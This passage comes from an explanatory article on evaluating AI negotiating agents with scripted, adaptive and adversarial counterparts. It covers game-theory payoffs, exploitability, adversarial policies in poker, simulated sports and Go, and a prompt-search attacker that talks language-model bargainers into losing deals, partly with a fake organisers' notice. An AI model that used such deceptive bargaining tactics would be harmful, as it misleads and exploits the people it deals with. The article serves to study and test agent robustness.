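# What tests of AI agents against hostile or reciprocating counterparts measure

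## How a counterpart that responds changes a test

AI agents now negotiate, buy, sell and share out resources for the people who deploy them, which means dealing with other parties that have their own interests. Researchers test how agents do this by having them play games in which each side earns points. The *tested agent* is the AI system whose behaviour or score the evaluation reports. The *counterpart* is the other player, which may be a few lines of code, a second AI model, an attacker trained to find weaknesses, or a person.

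A counterpart can react to what an agent does, unlike the questions in a written exam, which stay the same whatever the candidate answers. Two agents that enter the same test may therefore face quite different situations after a few moves, partly because of their own choices. The final score depends on how both players act, so a low score may mean that the agent played badly or that it met an opponent against whom nobody scores well. Telling these apart takes a little game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

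### Counterparts that ignore, punish or learn

Some counterparts make moves that don't depend on what the tested agent does. A program might accept every offer, reject every offer or toss a coin. Other programs follow a rule that refers to the agent's moves, such as "refuse to trade for one round with anyone who has just cheated". Both kinds are *scripted counterparts*, because the tester knows the rule in advance and can work out how the program will respond to any sequence of moves, or the odds of each response if it tosses a coin. An *adaptive counterpart* changes its strategy in response to the agent's behaviour, as a human trader does after a few bad deals. A program that punishes cheating also acts differently after the agent cheats, but it is still scripted because its rule doesn't change.

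A *hostile counterpart* tries to lower the tested agent's payoff or to profit at its expense. A *reciprocating counterpart* answers cooperation with cooperation and punishes defection. Either kind can follow a script or learn.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game for studying such dealings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. The entry also gives a version about trade, in which Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must choose whether to hand theirs over. Bill does better by keeping his cap whatever Rose does, because he ends up with two caps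 instead of one if she hands hers over, and one instead of none if she doesn't. The same holds for Rose, yet both would rather swap than keep the caps they have.

Handing over the cap is *cooperating*, and keeping it is *defecting*. Researchers usually put these numbers on the four outcomes, with the tested agent's points first:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
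| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the counterpart cooperates, the agent gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the counterpart defects, the agent gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting earns more points in both cases, so two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists call these payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0), and any four numbers with T > R > P > S produce a prisoner's dilemma. For repeated play, they usually also require R to be at least the average of T and S. Here that average is 2.5, so players who take turns defecting earn less than they would by always cooperating.

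### Repeated play and four strategies

In the repeated game, the same two players play many rounds and remember what happened, so a move can reward or punish an earlier one. A strategy is a complete rule for what to do after any history. Four are especially common. *Always-cooperate* and *always-defect* ignore the other player's moves. *Tit-for-tat*, which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects in every later round.

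Players' reasons to cooperate depend partly on whether they know when the game will end. Suppose both know that it lasts ten rounds. In round ten nobody can punish a defection, so both defect. Nothing that happens in round nine can then affect round ten, so both defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is backward induction, and it rules out cooperation between perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, people behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. Even for a rational player, cooperating until near the end can be rational if the player thinks there is some chance that the other is playing tit-for-tat.

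Many theorists avoid the problem by fixing a *continuation probability*, the chance that the game goes on after each round, so that players have no known last round to reason backwards from. Tests of language models often still use a fixed number of rounds, such as ten, which makes the arithmetic easy.

### Ten rounds, worked out

Three strategies take the place of the tested agent, and each plays ten rounds against three scripted counterparts. The table gives each strategy's average payoff per round.

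| Tested agent | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 5.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Always-cooperate | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

In a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, always-defect gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, because tit-for-tat copies its defection. Its total is 14 points, or 1.4 a round. When tit-for-tat is the tested agent and always-defect is the counterpart, tit-for-tat gets 0 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 0.9 a round.

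Always-defect ranks first by 2 points a round against always-cooperate, last by 1.6 against tit-for-tat, and narrowly first against always-defect. It makes the same ten moves in all three games, so the difference between its scores of 5.0 and 1.0 points a round comes entirely from the counterpart.

When scores are averaged across the columns, the ranking still depends on which columns are included. With equal weights, always-defect leads with about 2.5, ahead of tit-for-tat at 2.3 and always-cooperate at 2.0. Without the always-cooperate column, tit-for-tat leads with 1.95 and always-defect comes last with 1.2.

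A cleverer agent cannot score highest against every opponent either. An agent's *best response* to an opponent is the strategy that earns the most against that opponent. The best response to always-cooperate is to defect every round, which earns 5.0 a round. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns an average of 3.2 a round. These strategies begin with different moves, and the agent has to choose its first move before it has seen its opponent play.

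An agent's cooperation rate, like its earnings, depends on its counterpart. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates ten times against always-cooperate but only once against always-defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 language models across 38 games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most, at 71.5 per cent, and GPT-5 Nano least, at 1.5 per cent. Nine frontier models played only against scripts, while the other sixteen also played against one another, and some of those sixteen hardly ever cooperate. The two groups' cooperation rates may therefore differ partly because they faced different counterparts.

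Anthropic's small Haiku models, which were in the larger group, cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, against roughly 70 per cent for its frontier models. Affonso suggests that the company's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. That may be right, but a model that answers defection with defection will also appear less cooperative when its opponents defect more often, so comparing only the scripted games would be fairer. More cooperative opponents would hardly have raised GPT-5 Nano's rate, since it cooperated 2.1 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 1.0 per cent after a defection.

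### What only a defection brings out

The lower two rows of the ten-round table are identical except in the last column. Tit-for-tat defects only in reply to a defection, so it plays exactly like always-cooperate as long as the counterpart cooperates. Adding rounds does not help to distinguish the two agents, and neither does a counterpart that would punish a defection, because neither agent defects first. The counterpart must defect first, and in a ten-round game it must do so by round nine, because tit-for-tat answers a defection in the next round.

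Grim trigger would score 3.0, 3.0 and 0.9, the same as tit-for-tat in every column. Telling them apart requires a counterpart that defects and later cooperates. Suppose it defects in round one and cooperates in every later round, whatever the agent does. Tit-for-tat retaliates once, goes back to cooperating and averages 2.9. Grim trigger keeps defecting against a counterpart that never retaliates, and averages 4.5. The less forgiving agent scores higher, so a tester interested in forgiveness should examine the record of moves rather than the score.

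Affonso reports how often each model cooperates just after the other player has cooperated and just after it has defected. For Claude Opus 4.6 the rates are 92.8 and 4.5 per cent, which he likens to tit-for-tat. For Gemini 3 Flash they are 83.6 and 0.3 per cent, and he classes the model as a grudge-holder, consistent with grim trigger. These two rates are not enough to support the second label, because exact tit-for-tat also never cooperates straight after a defection, so a rate near zero fits both strategies. Distinguishing them requires looking at how the model behaves once its counterpart has returned to cooperation. The figures for the frontier models also come from a single run of each game against each script.

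### When the tested agent adjusts as well

Unlike the strategies in the table, language models can learn about their opponents. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) has a model play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against fixed strategies. For each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the paper estimates how probable the model thinks it is that the opponent always cooperates, and how likely the model is to defect. In a sample game against always-cooperate, the likelihood of defection rose sharply once the model had correctly identified the strategy. This single illustrative game doesn't show how common the pattern is. But an agent that plays this way starts in the 3.0 cell of the first column and moves towards 5.0 as the test goes on, so its average depends partly on how many rounds the tester allows.

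When both players are models, small differences can grow or vanish. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had each of four language models play ten rounds with the payoffs above against four scripts (the three in the table and a random player) and against a copy of itself. The researchers instructed every model to maximise its long-term payoff and to look for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play. They varied only the layout of that instruction and ran each condition thirty times.

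Turning the prose into a bulleted list cut cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.2 from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent, a drop of about 75 percentage points, while the average shift against the scripts was 27 points. Turning the prose into a table produced a shift of 59 points against the scripts but barely 1 between the copies. Both copies received the new layout, so the comparison changes the counterpart's instructions as well as its type. The second result still fits the ten-round table, since two players that both open by cooperating may never show how they would treat a defector or one that never retaliates.

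### Two ways for a score to mislead

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the trait it is said to measure. Suppose a tester uses an agent's score against tit-for-tat to measure how well the agent protects itself from exploitation. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate both earn 3.0, even though tit-for-tat limits its losses to a single round and always-cooperate can be exploited ten rounds in a row. The score is accurate, but it lacks construct validity as a measure of self-protection.

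*External validity* is whether a result holds outside the test. Always-defect earns 5.0 against always-cooperate, which accurately measures how well it does against counterparts that never retaliate, but its owner would get only 1.4 in a market full of tit-for-tat players. With language models, a game played for points also differs from business conducted in ordinary language for money, and Affonso lists the transfer from one to the other among the things his study does not test.

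Evaluators disagree about what kind of counterpart to use. Some want the strongest adversary the tester can find, so that the test exposes the agent's *exploitability*, meaning how much worse it does against its worst opponent than an optimal player would. Others prefer scripted probes, which are simple counterparts with known rules, each designed to bring out one feature of the agent's behaviour. A third group wants a realistic population of counterparts like those the agent will deal with in use. A fourth holds that no single opponent is enough, and that an agent's score should come from play against many different strategies.

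## The case for testing against the strongest adversary

The always-defect strategy earned 5.0 points a round against a counterpart that never retaliates, and a tester who used only that counterpart would have thought the strategy excellent. Advocates of hostile testing think many evaluations of AI agents make this mistake. An agent that bargains or trades for its owner will meet parties who gain when it does badly. Those parties can try one approach after another and repeat whatever works, and a list of attacks written in advance can't reproduce that.

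In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent can pass a fixed checklist of attacks and still lose heavily to an opponent that searches for profitable strategies. They prefer to fit such an opponent, usually called an *attacker*, to the agent and report how much it takes.

Hostile testing can also produce a result that holds against every opponent. If an agent loses at most two points to the worst opponent it could meet, it loses at most two points to any opponent, so its owner doesn't need to predict which opponents it will face. However, someone has to find the worst opponent first.

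### Exploitability in zero-sum games

The idea is simplest in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. Let u(a, b) be the tested agent's average payoff when it plays strategy a and its opponent plays strategy b. The opponent's best response is the b that makes this payoff as small as possible, and it gives the agent its worst-case payoff:

w(a) = the minimum of u(a, b) over all opponents b

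An optimal player picks the strategy whose worst case is highest. That highest worst case, v, is the value of the game, and an agent's exploitability is the amount by which it falls short:

exploitability of a = v − w(a)

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the optimal player picks each move a third of the time and breaks even on average against everybody, so the game's value is 0. A player who always picks rock loses every game to an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is 1. A player who picks rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each also does worst against that opponent, losing half the games and winning a quarter, so its exploitability is 0.25. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, the order reverses, with the always-rock player averaging 1 point a game, the half-rock player 0.25 and the optimal player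 0.

Calculating w(a) exactly requires considering every possible opponent, which is infeasible in large games and in any game played in ordinary language. Testers therefore search for a strong attacker and report how far it pushes the agent below v. The attacker is only one possible opponent and cannot push the agent below w(a), so the reported figure is a lower bound on exploitability.

The bound can be loose. Suppose a search against the half-rock player never tries paper. Rock breaks even against that player and scissors loses a quarter of a point a game, so the best attacker found wins nothing, and the tester reports an exploitability of 0 when the true figure is 0.25. A failed attack may therefore only mean that the search was bad, although a successful one, if it is more than luck, does prove that the agent has a weakness.

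### Poker programs that looked evenly matched

For years researchers compared programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em by having them play one another. The game can have more than 10^160 decision points, and nobody could compute a best response to a full strategy. At the Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2016, less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the players in every match between the top three programs. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.)

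Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an attacker called local best response to measure the programs on their own. At the start of a hand it treats every pair of cards that the program might hold as equally likely. After each of the program's moves, it asks the program how probable that move would have been with each possible pair, and updates the odds by Bayes' rule. It then looks one move ahead, on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards. If f is the chance that the program folds at once, q the attacker's chance of winning otherwise, *call* the amount it must add to stay in and x the size of its raise, the raise is worth

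f × pot + (1 − f) × [q × (pot + x) − (1 − q) × (call + x)]

The attacker picks the move with the highest value, and folds if nothing is worth more than zero.

This short-sighted player won more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand from each of the four competition programs it faced. A program that folded every hand would lose 750. The tournament ranked its entrants by tiny differences and did not reveal that these four could each lose more than three big blinds a hand to an opponent who knew their strategy. Ranking programs by how exploitable they are may also produce a different order. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but the attacker won about 4,020 from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1. Both figures are lower bounds, so they don't prove that Act1 is harder to exploit.

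The experiments also show that the result depends heavily on the attacker. When local best response could choose among 56 bet sizes from the first betting round, it won 619 from a 2013 program called Hyperborean. When Lisý and Bowling let it only check or call in the first two rounds, it won 5,062, about eight times as much. The restriction helped because it kept local best response from betting its own chips, or making the program fold, before the later cards were dealt.

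Local best response did even worse against a program that reasoned about every card but considered only a few bet sizes. When restricted to those same sizes, it lost 536 a hand, although a full best response under the same restriction won 90. When local best response could use all 56 sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 against the same program. A tester who had run only the restricted version would have concluded that the program was unbeatable.

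### Simulated sports and Go

The poker attacker could query the tested program about its whole strategy. The attacker in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) had much less information. It played simulated sports against robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, and it could see what the tested robot did but not the network that controlled it. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. The tested robot's network stayed fixed throughout, as a deployed model's usually does. The attacker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the tested robots.

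In one game a runner has to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker stopped it 47 per cent of the time, and the attacker stopped it 86 per cent of the time without ever standing up. The attacker lay on the ground in contorted positions, and seeing this disrupted the runner's control of its own body. To check that explanation, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of its games against the attacker, but lost 78 per cent of its games against the ordinary blocker. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the time, so an odd-looking opponent was not enough by itself to beat the runner.

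The attacks were less successful in sumo, where a player that falls over loses at once. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It won 62 and 45 per cent of its games against two of the three tested wrestlers, less often than the ordinary opponents did. So a tester who trains an attacker should still run the ordinary strong players and report whichever wins most often.

Retraining the runner against its attacker protected it from that attacker. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the search and found a new attacker that beat the retrained runner, this time by physically blocking it. They saw the change of method as a hopeful sign, because an attacker that has to make contact with its opponent is closer to playing the real game.

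Go was a harder case because its best programs had long been stronger than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that won nearly all its games against KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The attacker was a poor Go player by normal standards, but it lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones, a trick human experts could learn and use. Tom Tseng and others (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried three defences: training on hand-made positions of this type, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same idea.

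These attackers played a frozen copy of the tested agent as often as they liked. Even a trader who will meet an agent only once could often get similar practice, because many commercial agents run on models that anyone can rent, and a motivated trader could practise in private against something very close to the agent they mean to cheat. This much practice is less realistic when the agent's model and instructions are both secret.

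### An attacker rewarded only by profit

Wang and colleagues applied this method to language models in four games, each lasting at most ten turns, in which the players can send messages as well as make moves. In ultimatum bargaining, two players divide 100 points, and each has a cost of 30, so a share of 55 leaves a surplus of 25. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. In the first-price auction, both bidders value an item at 30, and whoever submits the higher sealed bid wins and pays that amount. In bilateral trade, a buyer who values a service at 80 haggles with a seller whose cost is 40. In the provision-point game, a project worth 70 to each player goes ahead if their secret pledges add up to 100, and otherwise both players get their money back.

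The attacker was always GPT-5.2. What the search changed was its prompt, and it went as follows:

1. Start from a plain prompt that explains the game and asks the model to maximise its own payoff.
2. Produce three variants of each prompt in the current pool.
3. Have every variant play against the frozen tested agent, and rank the variants by the attacker's average surplus.
4. Keep the best four, and go back to step 2, for five rounds in all.

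With these settings, the search tries at most about sixty prompts against each tested agent. It keeps a message if it makes money, whether it is hard bargaining or a fake notice from the test's organisers. Nobody labels the transcripts, and no second model judges them. The best attacker and the attacker with the original prompt then each play twenty new episodes. Both use the same model, so any extra profit comes from the search rather than from a more capable model.

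The table gives the average results for six models in ultimatum bargaining. The last column comes from a later experiment in which the agents had received written advice.

| Tested agent | Attacker's surplus, plain prompt | Attacker's surplus, after search | Agent's surplus, after search | Agent's surplus, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
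| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

With the plain prompt, the attacker took about half of what was available. Any deal leaves 40 points of surplus to divide (100 minus the two costs), so an attacker that gets more than 40 has talked the agent into a deal that leaves the agent worse off than walking away. Five of the six models made such deals on average. An agent can avoid this by comparing its share with its cost, without predicting anybody's behaviour.

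The two surplus columns together suggest that GPT-5.2 is not an exception, even though the attacker averaged just under 40 against it. For the other five models the columns add up to 40, so every episode ended in a deal. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 26. If both figures come from the same twenty episodes, GPT-5.2 accepted thirteen deals and lost about 20 points on each, and the seven episodes without a deal lowered the attacker's average.

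The search raised the attacker's average profit against all six models in the other games too. In bilateral trade, where the attacker was the buyer, five of the six sold below cost on average. GPT-OSS-120B sold its service for about 20 when it cost 40 to provide. In the provision-point game, the same model paid for the whole project every time, spending 100 on something worth 70 to it, while the attacker pledged nothing. In the auction, the attacker beat three of the models with winning bids that averaged less than 3.

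Wang and colleagues label their 95 per cent intervals as covering the gain in surplus, but the printed figures seem to cover the level of surplus after the search. For Kimi-K2, for example, the gain is 21.15, but the interval runs from 40.99 to 43.81, centred on 42.40. If the baseline is treated as exact and subtracted, the interval for GPT-5.2's gain of 18.85 is roughly 5 to 33. The main finding still holds, because every interval in all four games lies above the corresponding baseline. The intervals describe how one chosen attacker's results varied over twenty episodes, so they don't account for the possibility that a second search might have found a better or worse attacker.

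In the follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues selected the most damaging transcripts and asked each tested model to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules. They put the rules at the top of the model's prompt and ran the same attacker again. All six averages became positive (last column). The rules repaired known faults, but the agents still earned far less than the 18 to 20 points they would have earned against the plain attacker. An agent that had learned to refuse everything would also have improved from −25 to 0, but it would be useless for bargaining with honest people. The advised agents therefore need a second test against ordinary counterparts.

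They also need one against new attackers, given what happened to the retrained runner and the Go programs. The paper offers only what it calls preliminary evidence on this. Most of the advised agents withstood a renewed search, and a minority needed more rounds of training.

### How long to search and what to report

The outcome of a hostile test depends on how hard the tester tries. *AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026) gives a small illustration using artificial plans and a computed score on which 0.5 means that neither side is ahead. The plans scored 0.518 when the opponent could draw only one reply, 0.503 when it could choose from two, 0.492 with four and 0.480 with sixteen. A tester who stopped at two replies would conclude that the plans were slightly better than the opposition, but trying four would reverse that conclusion. The test used no live language model, so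 the size of the effect is not evidence about real agents.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, used a longer search. They had language models write a policy in advance for each of thirteen games and negotiations. They then froze that policy and let an attacker revise its own policy over ten rounds, with four matches per round to learn from. They measured the frozen policy's robustness as its lowest score in any round. Most methods reached their lowest score between rounds two and four. Later attackers often did less damage, which the researchers attribute to overfitting, and they conclude that ten rounds are usually enough.

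That conclusion holds for this kind of search, but a different kind might have found a lower result. Similarly, in poker, playing more hands would not have helped an attacker whose problem was its rule for choosing bets.

The lowest of ten scores also partly reflects bad luck. Suppose an agent wins half its matches whatever the attacker does, and each round's score is based on four matches. The agent has about a 48 per cent chance of losing all four in at least one of the ten rounds, which would make its lowest score zero. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing the attacker on one set of matches and measuring its effect on another, as Wang and colleagues did with their twenty new episodes.

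Even after a thorough search, evaluators still have to decide how to summarize the results of many attacks in one number. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) ran 432 versions of one attack against five agents. The attackers distorted what a simulated robot senses and were not rival players, but the statistical problem is the same. By both mean and median, the top-ranked agent was one that failed catastrophically under some of the attacks, while an agent that never did ranked lower.

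They recommend averaging the scores from the worst few per cent of attacks, a measure statisticians call conditional value at risk. For 432 attacks and a 5 per cent tail, this is the average of the 22 or so lowest scores. It is less affected by a single outlier than the minimum is, and it doesn't hide severe failures as the mean does. The tester still has to choose the size of the tail, which can change which method scores better. On one simulated walking robot, the paper's own training method scored higher than an older one in the worst 2 per cent of attacks but lower in wider tails.

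Andam and colleagues tested agents that control a running robot. The agent with the highest reward when nobody interfered, 5,666, had the lowest reward under its worst attack, −89, so ordinary scores can miss how vulnerable an agent is. They also compared the settings that produced the strongest attacks on six differently trained agents and found little overlap. If a tester tunes an attack on one agent and reuses it on the others, the others will look safer than they are. For a fair comparison, the tester should search for the strongest attack on each agent separately, with the same search effort each time.

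### Spiteful and profit-seeking opponents

In a zero-sum game, an opponent makes the same moves whether it wants to hurt the agent or enrich itself, so "strongest" has a clear meaning. In trade and bargaining, those two aims can lead to different moves, because both sides gain from a deal. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games partly for this reason, remarking that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity such as driving.

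The ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows how far the two goals can diverge. Suppose that the opponent knows both the number of rounds and the tested agent's strategy. A *spiteful* opponent minimises the agent's points, and a *profit-maximising* one maximises its own. The agent's average payoffs per round are then:

| Tested agent | Spiteful opponent | Profit-maximising opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 1.0 | 1.0 |
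| Tit-for-tat | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Always-cooperate | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The spiteful opponent defects in every round, so tit-for-tat scores slightly lower against it than always-defect does. The profit-maximising opponent plays its best response to each agent. Against tit-for-tat, it defects only in the tenth round and earns 32 points to tit-for-tat's 27. Against always-defect, it defects in every round. Always-defect is therefore more robust when tested against the spiteful opponent, but tit-for-tat earns nearly three times as much as always-defect against the profit-maximising one.

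Exploitability, as defined for zero-sum games, is how far a strategy's score in the spiteful column falls below the most that any strategy can guarantee itself, which here is 1.0 points a round. It is 0 for always-defect, 0.1 for tit-for-tat and 1.0 for always-cooperate. The measure correctly identifies always-cooperate as the agent that any opponent can exploit. But always-defect gets the best possible score, even though it earns only 1.4 points a round against tit-for-tat, when cooperating throughout would have earned it 3.0.

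When the attacker maximises its own profit, a better search for strategies can help the tested agent. Suppose a search against tit-for-tat finds only always-defect, which earns the attacker 1.4 a round and leaves the agent with 0.9. A longer search may find that cooperating for nine rounds earns the attacker 3.2 a round, and the agent's payoff triples. The attacker's profit is still a lower bound on what the best attacker could make, but it no longer bounds the harm to the agent.

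An opponent may also want to finish ahead, regardless of the totals. Tit-for-tat can never fall more than 5 points behind, because after one successful defection the opponent has to let tit-for-tat catch up before another can succeed. Any opponent that defects in the last round finishes exactly 5 points ahead, whether it cooperated in the other nine rounds or in none of them. Tit-for-tat's total can therefore range from 9 to 27 against opponents that all beat it by the same margin.

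Shen and colleagues scored their games in this way, giving 1 for finishing ahead, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for finishing behind. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, one method soon settled on constant defection. Its robustness score was 0.469, close to a tie, and none of the other eight methods scored above 0.133. Shen and colleagues explain that constant defection cannot be exploited, which is true if the aim is to avoid being outscored. But two such agents get 1 point each per round when they could have had 3 each by cooperating, which would matter to an owner who cared about points. In an ultimatum game, the same scoring gives a player 0.5 for rejecting an offer of 49 out of 100, since both players then get nothing, and 0 for accepting it.

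The two readings of "strongest" also lead to different conclusions about the bargaining results of Wang and colleagues. GPT-5.2 resisted best if we judge by the attacker's earnings, which were 39.10 against GPT-5.2 and 42.40 against Kimi-K2. But Kimi-K2 lost only 2.40 points an episode while GPT-5.2 lost 13.10, and the agent's own losses are what matter to its owner. Whenever GPT-5.2 and the attacker failed to agree, the attacker missed out on a large profit, which improved GPT-5.2's result on the first measure, but the deals GPT-5.2 did accept were very bad for it.

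A purely spiteful bargainer would have been less informative than either. It can hold any agent to zero by refusing every offer, however skilled the agent is. The test would separate agents that accept losses from those that don't, but a gifted negotiator and a program that rejects every offer would both score zero.

Wang and colleagues expect that real attacks on commercial agents will mostly aim at profit, which seems right for fraud and hard bargaining. A firm that wants to drive a rival out of business is closer to a spiteful attacker, since it may accept losses to inflict larger ones. A tester can run both kinds of attacker and report both results. Always-defect scores 1.0 a round against either, while tit-for-tat scores 0.9 against the spiteful attacker and 2.7 against the profit-seeking one. The agent's owner can then see that tit-for-tat does 0.1 points a round worse than always-defect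 in the worst case, but 1.7 points better against an attacker that only wants profit.

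## The case for scripted counterparts with known rules

A search for the worst attacker measures how much an agent can lose, but often leaves the cause unclear. In Wang and colleagues' bargaining tests, GPT-5.2 accepted loss-making deals when it faced a prompt that had been revised over up to five rounds. The cause might have been the attacker's tone, its opening demand or a false claim about the rules.

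Advocates of scripted testing want a counterpart whose rule is simple enough to write down. If the tester changes one part of that rule, such as whether the counterpart defects in round one, then any difference in the agent's behaviour beyond chance comes from that change. The tester can also work out the best reply in advance and compare the agent's play with it. Anyone who doubts the result can run the same script again.

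### Programmed partners and planned replies

Psychologists used scripted partners to study people long before anyone used them to test machines. In many prisoner's dilemma experiments of the 1960s, subjects believed they were playing another person, but the experimenter's program chose the partner's moves. Two live players influence each other, so when both cooperate it is hard to say who is responsible. To avoid this problem, an experimenter can give one group a tit-for-tat partner and another a partner that cooperates equally often on a fixed schedule. If the first group cooperates more, the reason must be that its partner responded to its moves.

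Stuart Oskamp reviewed such experiments in 1971, in *Effects of Programmed Strategies on Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Other Mixed-Motive Games*. He found that people generally cooperated more with tit-for-tat than with programs that ignored what they did. (People who know that their partner is a computer may play differently.)

A second technique, the *strategy method*, does without a live partner. Introduced by the economist Reinhard Selten in 1967, it has subjects state in advance how they would reply to every move the other player might make. In an ultimatum game, for example, the responder says which of the possible offers they would accept. The experimenter learns how each subject would treat a very low offer, even if nobody makes one.

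Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness (2011), in *The Strategy versus the Direct-Response Method*, surveyed 29 comparisons between the strategy method, in which people plan their replies in advance, and live play. Sixteen found no difference, four found one, and nine gave mixed results. Whenever an experimental treatment had an effect under the strategy method, it also had an effect in live play. But people punished less when they planned their replies than when they had just been treated badly. The strategy method is therefore fairly reliable for finding out whether something matters to people, but it may understate how hard they retaliate.

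A complete plan for a repeated game is very long. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a player in a ten-round game could face 349,525 histories, counting the empty one before round one. No person could answer for all of them. With a language model, a tester can at least stop the game at any point, copy it, and ask for the next move after each possible reply. The model has no access to the other copies, so each answer is a live response to one history.

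Testers can also ask a model for its plan in advance, as Shen and colleagues did when they had models write a policy for each game. The human results are a reason to compare the plan with how the model actually plays before using the plan to predict how it would punish.

### Four probabilities

A tester can describe an agent more briefly by considering only the last round and recording how often the agent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes. The table gives these four probabilities for some simple strategies. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches.

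| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the counterpart defected | After only the agent defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four numbers and the agent's first move fully describe its strategy if its choices depend only on the previous round. A language model's choices may depend on earlier rounds too, in which case the numbers are averages over different histories. Even then, they are more informative than Affonso's two rates, which ignore the model's own last move. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, for example, differ only in the third column, which covers rounds after the agent defected and the counterpart cooperated.

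But simple scripts leave much of the table blank. A counterpart that always cooperates can produce only the outcomes in the first and third columns, and one that always defects can produce only those in the second and fourth. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that never defects first reaches only the first column. When played by the agent, neither tit-for-tat nor grim trigger reaches the third column against any of these three scripts, so their scores were identical in the ten-round games.

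Occasional random moves solve this problem. Suppose a tit-for-tat counterpart defects once at random. In the next round, an agent playing tit-for-tat defects in response, while the counterpart copies the agent's earlier cooperation. Only the agent defects in that round, so its next move fills in the third column.

An agent that never defects will never reach the third or fourth column, whatever its counterpart does. To fill those columns, the tester has to alter the agent's moves, for example by recording a defection where the agent chose to cooperate. This has a drawback with language models, since the model will read a history containing a choice it didn't make.

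The number of random moves also affects how precisely a test can measure the agent's responses. If a counterpart has a 10 per cent chance of defecting in each round and otherwise cooperates, a ten-round game produces an average of 0.9 defections that the agent can reply to, since a defection in the last round gets no reply. In 39 per cent of games there are none. Thirty games give about 27 replies. If the agent forgives half the time, the 95 per cent margin of error on that rate is about 19 percentage points. A counterpart that tosses a coin every round would give about 135 replies and a margin of about 8 points, but it would no longer be worth cooperating with.

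### Fingerprinting

Daniel Ashlock and Eun-Youn Kim (2008), in *Fingerprinting*, turned random moves into a systematic test. The agent plays against a simple probe, usually tit-for-tat, modified so that in each round it cooperates at random with probability x, defects at random with probability y, and otherwise follows its original strategy. The agent's *fingerprint* is its average payoff over a very long game, as a function of x and y.

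For some agents the function is easy to find. Always-cooperate meets a defection only when the probe defects at random, so it averages 3(1 − y) points a round. Always-defect meets cooperation only when the probe cooperates at random, so it averages 1 + 4x. For tit-for-tat the average works out at

(3x² + 5xy + y²) / (x + y)²

The following table gives the results at three settings, with the usual payoffs.

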